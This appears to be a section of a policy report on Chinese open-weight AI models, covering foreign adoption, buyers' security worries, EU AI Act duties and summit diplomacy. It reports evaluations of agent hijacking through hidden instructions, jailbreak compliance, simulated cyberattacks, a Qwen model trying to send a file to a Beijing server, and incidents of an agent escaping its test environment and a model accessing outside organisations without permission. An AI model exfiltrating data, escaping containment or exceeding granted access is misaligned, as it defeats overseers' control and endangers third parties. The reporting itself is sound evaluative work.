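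Official support seems strongest where a frontier risk also threatens the state, as cyberattacks do. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The commerce ministry cited AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself as one reason for the export controls. Moonshot and Tencent limited their models' hacking abilities in autumn 2026. Officials would probably be less sympathetic to a Chinese developer that delayed a profitable model because it might one day escape control.

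The division of work between ministries adds to the difficulty. The companies made their safety promises through bodies under MIIT, which is also responsible for spreading AI quickly, while the CAC supervises the framework that gives more weight to loss of control. If the CAC added tests for loss of control to the assessments that public AI services already have to pass, the tests would apply to every developer serving Chinese users, including Moonshot. But those assessments cover services offered inside China, so a developer that only published weights for others to run could still avoid them.

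## Do foreign users reward Chinese open-weight models for safety?

Customers outside China used far more Chinese AI in 2026 than the year before, and most Chinese developers increasingly depend on that demand. If those customers preferred developers with good safety records, they could give developers an incentive to improve safety that neither the US nor the Chinese government controls. So far they seem to choose mainly on price. No published safety result is known to have won or lost a Chinese developer a foreign customer, though companies rarely explain such decisions in public.

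### How much foreigners use the models

The most widely quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many competing models through one connection. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens, and Chinese models accounted for about 111 trillion of them, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row.

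The national totals probably leave out many lower-ranked models from both countries. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5 to 11 October, with 86.7 trillion going to Chinese models and 19 trillion to American ones. That leaves 66 trillion unaccounted for. The top five models, all Chinese, account for nearly 82 trillion, so the Chinese total has room for only one or two more large models.

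China's share is therefore probably somewhat higher than reported, but its lead over the United States is hard to measure. *Chinesische KI-Modelle gewinnen im Ausland an Beliebtheit* (2026), published on a Chinese state news site, claims that Chinese models had 14.1 times the traffic of American ones in late July, but this figure may have the same flaw.

Use is also concentrated in a few models. In that October week, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens (24% of the total) and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash handled 12.2 trillion (7%). No Qwen or Kimi model was in the top five.

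These totals don't separate foreign users from Chinese ones. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn has a better figure for foreign demand. It reports that Chinese models processed about 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January. In early 2025 the share was below 10%.

OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Token share is also a poor measure of spending. If Chinese models handle 53% of the tokens at a quarter of the American price, they account for only about 22% of the spending. Some of that goes to independent companies that host the open weights rather than to the developers.

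The ranking by downloads is different. Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from an August report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, cited in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). But downloads don't show how many users a model has, because automated systems can download the same files many times.

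The number of models that other people have built on Qwen is a better indication of how many developers work with it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports over 100,000 on Hugging Face in March. Zhang reports more than 300,000 by August, but that number comes from the Qwen team.

A strong model doesn't automatically attract users. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 did in its first month.

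A few companies have said publicly which Chinese models they use. Coinbase's chief executive said in July that the cryptocurrency exchange had made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 default tools for its engineers. Lindy, a start-up in San Francisco, moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June.

Siemens is a weaker example than some reports suggest. In *欧盟的"有条件需要"*, a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying (2026) describes the company as building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal. Siemens says only that it is exploring how Qwen could support that software. The more definite part of its deal with Alibaba is to offer engineering simulations in the cloud to customers in China.

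*KI aus China?* (2026), a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that German companies hardly use Chinese AI applications and that American suppliers are extending their lead in Germany. The research firm Gartner forecasts much wider adoption globally, according to China Daily's *Gartner: Half of global enterprises to adopt Chinese AI models by 2027* (2026).

Both could be right, because a company can buy software that runs on a Chinese model without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but much of this use is hard to track.

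### Why they choose Chinese models

Foreign users most often give price as their reason for choosing Chinese models. Alibaba charges foreign customers about 40% of the Claude Opus price for input to Qwen3.8-Max and 24% for output. Lindy said its Claude bill had exceeded its entire payroll, and Zhang Ying reports that changing models cut Lindy's running costs by about 95%. Coinbase almost halved its AI costs, but it credits better routing and the reuse of earlier results as well as the cheaper models.

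The price advantage is smaller against cheap American models. CAISI (2026) compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, on tasks that both solved. List prices alone would have been misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

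The models are also good enough for most work. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April.

Another attraction is that customers can run the models on their own hardware. Their documents never leave their machines, they can retrain the model for their own purposes, and no supplier can switch it off. That last advantage became much easier to explain in June 2026.

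On Friday 12 June, Anthropic disabled all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access, according to Fortune's AI editor (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it an "export controls directive" that cited national security powers. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day, nearly three weeks after customers lost the models (statement reproduced in Willison 2026).

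The Financial Times, as cited by Zhang Ying, found that the episode deeply affected how European companies think about foreign suppliers. French President Macron warned at the G7 summit that month about an American off switch.

But the shutdown can't explain most of the growth in the United States. Chinese models' share of American companies' OpenRouter traffic had been rising since January and overtook American models' share in March, three months before the order. The Chinese share briefly reached 63% in the first week of July, as Anthropic was restoring access, so the shutdown may have raised it slightly.

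Chinese models are also a less dependable alternative than they look. Beijing's planned export controls could lock out companies that rely on these models as well, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. Weights that a customer has already downloaded would keep working, but the customer might not get the next version.

### Why others refuse them

People who avoid Chinese models have at least four worries: that their data will reach China, that the code or weights contain hidden flaws, that the models repeat Chinese political censorship, and that criminals will misuse them.

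*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company. This finding concerns DeepSeek's own service. Customers who run the weights themselves, or use a host outside China, don't send their requests to DeepSeek.

**Hidden flaws.** In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried during a cybersecurity test to send a test file to an Alibaba cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's isolated environment blocked the connection. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Cohere saw the behaviour less than once in 100,000 calls, and that the model did what it was supposed to when researchers repeated the prompt. Critics called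 the experiment flawed and pointed out that Cohere sells competing models. One blocked connection doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour.

The episode does show how hard it is to rule such things out. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of calls, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A tester who makes 10,000 calls has about a 10% chance of catching a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 calls. To have a 95% chance, the tester needs about 300,000 calls. A deliberately hidden trigger would be even harder to find, because it might depend on a phrase that no tester would think to try.

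Ordinary security weaknesses are easier to measure. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

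Zhipu did much better a year later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried to make it carry out four malicious tasks. The test used the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none of the chosen attacks worked. Software that kept searching for new attacks took longer to find one that worked against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but it took even longer against American closed models.

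**Censorship.** NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, adds that the Chinese authorities want models to steer opinion as well as leave information out, which a user may not notice. This should matter more to a newspaper or school than to a company that only uses a model to write code.

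**Misuse.** GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the safeguards). But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how far the model can be misused, because it tried only prompts and didn't strip the safeguards from the weights.

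CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, just before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than attacking a real company.

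The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability is also shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### What a safety pledge does for a buyer

The Seoul commitments deal mainly with misuse and loss of control, so they offer little to a buyer who is worried about anything else.

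| Worry | Does running the model on one's own machines help? | Would keeping the Seoul commitments help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes, if the machines are secure | No |
| Hidden flaws | Partly, if the machines can't connect to the internet freely | A little, if red-teaming finds the flaw |
| Political censorship | No, though retraining may reduce it | No |
| Misuse by others | No, because users can remove the safeguards | Yes, especially if the developer withholds dangerous weights |

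The AIIA commitments look somewhat more useful to buyers, because they cover data encryption and data poisoning. But a developer's own promise won't reassure buyers who fear the developer will hand over data when the Chinese state asks for it.

Misuse also mostly hurts people other than the companies that choose the model. If a criminal uses GLM-5.2 to attack a hospital, a software company that chose it for cheap coding loses nothing. That company has a direct interest in whether attackers can hijack its own agents, but much less in whether strangers can use the same weights to build a weapon. A firm that tests its clients' security may even prefer a model that seldom refuses to write attack code.

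Government bans don't reward safety pledges either, since a developer could publish an excellent safety framework without getting any of these bans lifted. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 after the company failed to satisfy the regulator about its handling of personal data, and Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices a few days later on security grounds. The American bans on military and civilian use depend on who made the model or where the company is based.

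### Has a safety result ever changed a decision?

No publicly known survey, procurement rule or contract shows a buyer making the purchase of a Chinese model depend on its frontier-safety results. The closest thing is an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement (NIST). But Chinese developers have little chance of winning that business.

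*China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) describes a poll by the London consultancy Public First in which many people thought that China's AI was ahead in the global race but trusted it less. Greater trust might therefore bring in more customers. The poll is only weak evidence of this, because the people who answer such polls don't usually choose their company's software, and distrust of China may have nothing to do with a developer's testing.

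Users' behavior after bad safety results is more informative. NIST reported in a September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek has since become the most popular choice among American companies on OpenRouter. It released better and cheaper models in the meantime, so the evaluation may have driven away some customers without stopping its growth, but any such loss was too small to show up in the traffic.

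The House Homeland Security Committee describes an older example involving Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks. Some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to have it removed. Official warnings, like safety results, seem to have little effect on buyers with tight budgets unless they come with a rule.

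A developer has about the same chance of winning most foreign customers' business whether or not it makes a safety commitment, so p1 and p0, as defined earlier, are nearly the same for these customers. Some large companies may apply stricter checks in private. Banks and hospitals, for example, have more to lose from a hijacked agent than a start-up does.

Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests how safety might still help sell a model. In August 2026 the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

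eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu also restricted the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. All of this was good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release immediately makes it sound very capable. GLM 5.3 Flash was the second most used model on OpenRouter two months later, so the delay doesn't seem to have hurt Zhipu abroad. But there is no sign that customers chose the model because of the company's caution.

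### How trust could depend on conduct

Outside evaluations could give careful developers evidence to show customers. DeepSeek has commissioned one from Concordia AI, but a test by a foreign government would probably persuade more buyers abroad. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, is not neutral. When it published its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary used them to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But it has also credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking and DeepSeek V4 Pro with good value, which makes its criticism easier to believe.

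Developers' own figures are a poor substitute for outside evaluation. DeepSeek's results showed V4 Pro matching American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's showed it matching one that was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, Zhipu had reported no results for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

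Open weights let others repeat a test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A customer could do the same. But some of CAISI's most useful tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. If CAISI published them, developers could train their models on the questions.

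A customer also needs to know that it is running the model that the evaluators tested. Digital signatures could settle this:

1. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the weight files. Changing even one number in the files changes the hash.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that only it holds.
3. The evaluator publishes the hash of the version it tested.
4. The customer, or the company hosting the model, computes the hash of its own copy and checks that it matches.

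This would matter a lot for Qwen, which has hundreds of thousands of modified versions, because a good result for the original is weak evidence about a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing. But a signature only proves where the files came from, so it wouldn't reveal a flaw that the developer had hidden in the weights.

With signatures, cloud hosts could also demand independent test results for the exact version of a model they list. If hosts did this, developers would have a commercial reason to commission tests before release, because a model without results would reach fewer paying users on its first day.

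A host that alone asked for safety tests would probably lose price-conscious customers to one that didn't, so the large hosts would have to act together or a government would have to require the tests. The hosts might agree most easily on tests for hijacking, because the victims would be their own customers. The risk that strangers could misuse a cheap, popular model gives hosts less reason to turn it away.

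## What does European law offer a Chinese developer that complies?

The European Union lets Chinese developers offer their models to its roughly 450 million consumers if they follow the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. A Chinese company can meet the Act's conditions because they depend on how a developer documents, tests and protects its models, whereas American restrictions mostly depend on where a company comes from, which no safety commitment can change. In principle, the EU can therefore deny market access to developers that neglect safety. But no major Chinese developer has signed the voluntary code that accompanies the Act, and the EU isn't known to have penalised any of them for breaking the Act.

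### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. The company can be based anywhere and needn't charge for the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading the weights to a public site where people in the EU can download them counts as making the model available there. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and it will base its decisions on the guidelines.

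A developer's duties depend on whether its model is open source and whether it poses systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main ones:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
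| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

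To qualify for the open-source relief, a developer must publish the weights and also let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence that requires users above a certain size to negotiate separate terms doesn't qualify, and some newer Chinese licences do this. The developer can still sell optional services alongside the model and forbid specific uses that would seriously endanger the public.

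The duties for systemic risk last as long as the model is on the market, but open-weight developers can't monitor or update the copies on other people's machines. They will hear about an incident only if someone reports it.

### Which models pose systemic risk?

The law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Some commentary gets this wrong. Zhang Ying, for example, treats the threshold as equivalent to about 70 billion parameters. But the number of parameters doesn't determine the amount of computing, because developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. The rule of thumb introduced earlier takes both into account:

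training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Tencent (2026) gives its Hy4 preview model 770 billion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active (in use at once). Such a model passes the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

That is a realistic amount of text, since the Commission's worked examples include two small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Counting all 770 billion parameters would wrongly put the crossing point at about 2 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter for every token crosses the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so training it on 10 trillion would leave it at less than half the threshold.

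The formula covers only the main training run. The guidelines also count fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, including data that the developer throws away. They don't count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a stronger model that the developer distils. The last exclusion helps companies that rely on distillation, since they can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without counting the computing used to train it. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a model close to the threshold could be placed above or below it.

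DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 led EU policymakers to consider changing the compute threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. China's proposed export controls would use a threshold ten times as high, so a developer could be well over the EU threshold without reaching the Chinese compute threshold.

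A developer whose model passes the threshold can still contest the classification by arguing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as AI improves. Chinese developers whose models are several months behind might have a good case, but they would have to prove it and couldn't rely on the safeguards they had added. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Parameter count does matter for that decision, as one of several criteria in the annex reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*.

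### What a developer gains by signing the code

The EU code offers developers a ready-made way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

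According to the guidelines, the Commission will monitor signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may reduce a signatory's fine to reflect what the company did under the code. Signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

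The legal certainty is limited because following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, as following official EU technical standards would once they exist. New signatories also get less than the first ones did. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. A group with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can also demand safety measures or have a model taken off the market.

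Signing the code makes compliance cheaper, so it appeals mainly to developers that already intend to comply. If complying costs a developer €10 million using its own methods and €7 million using the code, signing saves it €3 million. But if it expects to lose only €2 million in fines and European business by ignoring the law, it has no financial reason to comply either way. The code becomes attractive only when the expected loss rises above €7 million. The EU could raise that loss by enforcing the law more strictly. Simplifying the code would help less, unless the cost of following it fell below €2 million.

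Complying may already take fairly little extra work for some Chinese developers. DeepSeek's December policy overlaps with much of the safety chapter. A developer can also sign that chapter alone, as the American company xAI did, and prove in some other way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties. Developers whose models are below the threshold can sign it too.

### Why have Chinese developers stayed away?

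On 9 September 2026, the Commission's list contained 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. No major Chinese developer was on the list, and none is known to have signed by early December. Meta, an American company, wasn't on the list either.

Chinese AI developers also stayed out of a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. It helps companies follow separate rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can read. The rules also cover products built on open-source models. About 190 organisations have signed the code, but the computer maker Lenovo is the only Chinese company that Zhang Ying names among them. Chinese developers already have to label AI-generated content at home, so the technical work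 is probably not the main obstacle.

Zhang Ying suggests that Chinese developers may not have signed the transparency code because they feared Chinese export limits. Signing the code and promoting open weights in Europe might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of those weights sooner. Even hosting a model in Europe for European customers might require a Chinese export licence or a review of data transfers. But Zhang Ying quotes no developer who gives this explanation, and the fear of export limits seems more likely to discourage developers from releasing weights in Europe than from signing a code.

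Events since then have weakened the explanation. Zhang Ying wrote in August, two months before Beijing proposed its controls. Those controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through APIs. DeepSeek and MiniMax then received permission to license open-source models overseas. If export limits had been the main obstacle, those two companies should have become the most likely to sign, but neither is known to have signed.

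Secrecy may be another reason, though there is no direct evidence for it. A developer that expects a model to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training starts. It must report how much computing it will use and how it worked out the figure. Chinese labs that rent restricted American chips through foreign partners may not want to discuss their computing with a Western authority. They could base the estimate on the model's design without mentioning hardware, and the Commission must keep what it learns confidential. But the technical documentation also covers computing resources, and the Commission can ask to see it. These duties apply whether or not a company signs, so a lab worried about secrecy would have a reason to avoid the AI Office altogether.

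The simplest explanation is that signing seemed to offer Chinese developers little. The European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, and European companies were adopting Chinese models anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have already checked whether the rules applied to them, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the regulator, so the account is first-hand, but the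 firm also sells help with compliance.

There is no public evidence that a Chinese company received a request from the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wouldn't name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, outside evaluators and how they monitored the use of their models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions.

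Those criteria could easily cover Chinese developers. Two weeks later, the code had only 22 signatories, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received copyright questions had probably not signed it. Some of these may well have been Chinese, but they could also have been small European or American firms.

The known recipients of these requests are American. In October Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, according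 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission's warnings have been stronger than its enforcement. On 11 September a spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but it isn't known to have done so to any developer, Chinese or American. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

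A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that the AI Office will deal with OpenAI and Anthropic first. But ignoring a formal request is risky, because the Commission can fine a company for that alone, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission doesn't first have to prove that the company's models are unsafe. Outsiders can also start a case, because the AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports.

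### Can the law reach a company with little business in Europe?

The Commission has the most power over Chinese companies with other business in Europe. ByteDance earns advertising revenue there through TikTok, so it could hardly ignore a fine. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less to lose. The Commission could fine them at least as easily, but it would probably struggle to collect the money in China. For a company with no significant assets in Europe, the real penalty is roughly the value of the European customers it would lose, however large the fine.

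A developer can also leave the EU market legally. Under the guidelines, if it supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product sold in the EU, the original developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company selling the product takes over the provider's duties. For a model with systemic risk, that company would have to evaluate and secure a model it didn't train. Few companies could do that, so the developer would probably lose most of its European business customers, but EU law would no longer require it to do any safety work on the model.

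Recalling a model works well when the developer hosts it. The Commission could have the European service shut down, much as Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in 2025. But a recall can't delete weights that people have already downloaded, and the powers listed in the guidelines apply to providers and don't mention websites that host copies. For open weights, the threat therefore mainly concerns the developer's next model.

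Another gap concerns people who modify a published model. As a rough rule, the guidelines treat them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, or more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. Stripping a model's safeguards can take far less, as little as a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Someone who made a model dangerous this way would have none of a provider's duties unless the Commission decided that the change affected systemic risk enough to count. It could do so because the one-third rule is only indicative.

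Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This extra time matters little for the models that now attract the most users, because the main Chinese developers release new flagships so often.

European companies that build on Chinese models may be able to put more pressure on developers than a distant fine can. To meet their own legal duties, these companies need to know what a model can do and where it fails. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer has to give them this information even if the weights are open. They could refuse to use the model without it, or complain to the AI Office. There is no public sign yet that any European customer has done either with a Chinese developer.

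## What are summit invitations and international standing worth?

A developer with few customers in Europe can ignore a European fine, but it may still want to be seen as one of the world's leading AI companies. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and a host can easily offer or refuse that recognition. So far hosts have asked for very little in return, and there is little evidence that the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments signed to gain international standing.

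### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists only two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, among the confirmed attendees. Twenty of the 40 industry organisations there were American, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The main declaration was for countries to sign, and neither Chinese company is known to have promised anything.

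A smaller group of ten companies, ten countries and the EU met on the second day and backed plans to test new models for dangerous abilities before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group included neither China's government nor any Chinese company. The participants expected governments to work with others that had "aligned interests", so politics probably decided who took part. Alibaba and Tencent could attend the summit without making a safety promise, but making one probably wouldn't have got them into the second-day session.

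The organisers of the May 2024 Seoul summit approached Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed the voluntary commitments. *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (Jeans, 2024) reports that China's government took part in the summit but did not join the agreement. On the second day, 14 companies signed a separate pledge on responsible development and use. The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"* names 13 of them, and none is Chinese.

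Companies had promised in Seoul to produce safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Concordia AI reports that China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who far outranked the vice minister who went to Bletchley. Its account of the Paris summit describes an event held by Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, and mentions no commercial developer.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the focus of the summits had moved from extreme risks to the practical effects of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Companies there signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that they promised to publish anonymised statistics on AI use by the next summit and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. The 11 signatories it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Indian companies,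 but no Chinese one. That list may be incomplete, but a Chinese company that signed would have promised nothing about dangerous abilities or withholding a model.

Chinese companies mostly stayed away from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) reported that India had formally invited China, and an Indian diplomat quoted in NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* expected it to come. But *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that China was "all but absent". A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", although China's government endorsed the final declaration.

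The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, during a busy season for launches. Zhipu released its GLM-5 model five days before the opening, while rivals rushed to release theirs, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5*. India and China are also strategic adversaries. Any of these could explain the absence, but a company that badly wanted the standing could have sent someone.

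### What a place at a summit could bring

Standing could help a company to meet officials and customers, get press coverage, recruit staff and win credit at home.

The best evidence on the value of meeting officials and customers at a summit comes from New Delhi, though it concerns companies from outside China. Prime Minister Modi held a round table with chief executives. Anthropic announced a partnership with the Indian IT company Infosys, and OpenAI became the first customer of a data-centre business in the Tata group. But The Asia Group also lists deals by AMD, Qualcomm and G42, and it doesn't name any of them as signatories, so companies apparently didn't need to sign anything to do business there.

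A Chinese company might have been less welcome. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Signing the Seoul commitments also did not keep Zhipu off the US Entity List.

Zhipu did get publicity. In its announcement from Seoul, the UK government named Zhipu and an Emirati research institute before it listed all 16 signatories, evidently to show how far the agreement reached. It also printed a statement by Zhipu's chief executive alongside those from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers wanted Chinese support, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that signed. Publicity would be a smaller reward for a second or third Chinese signatory, which would make less news.

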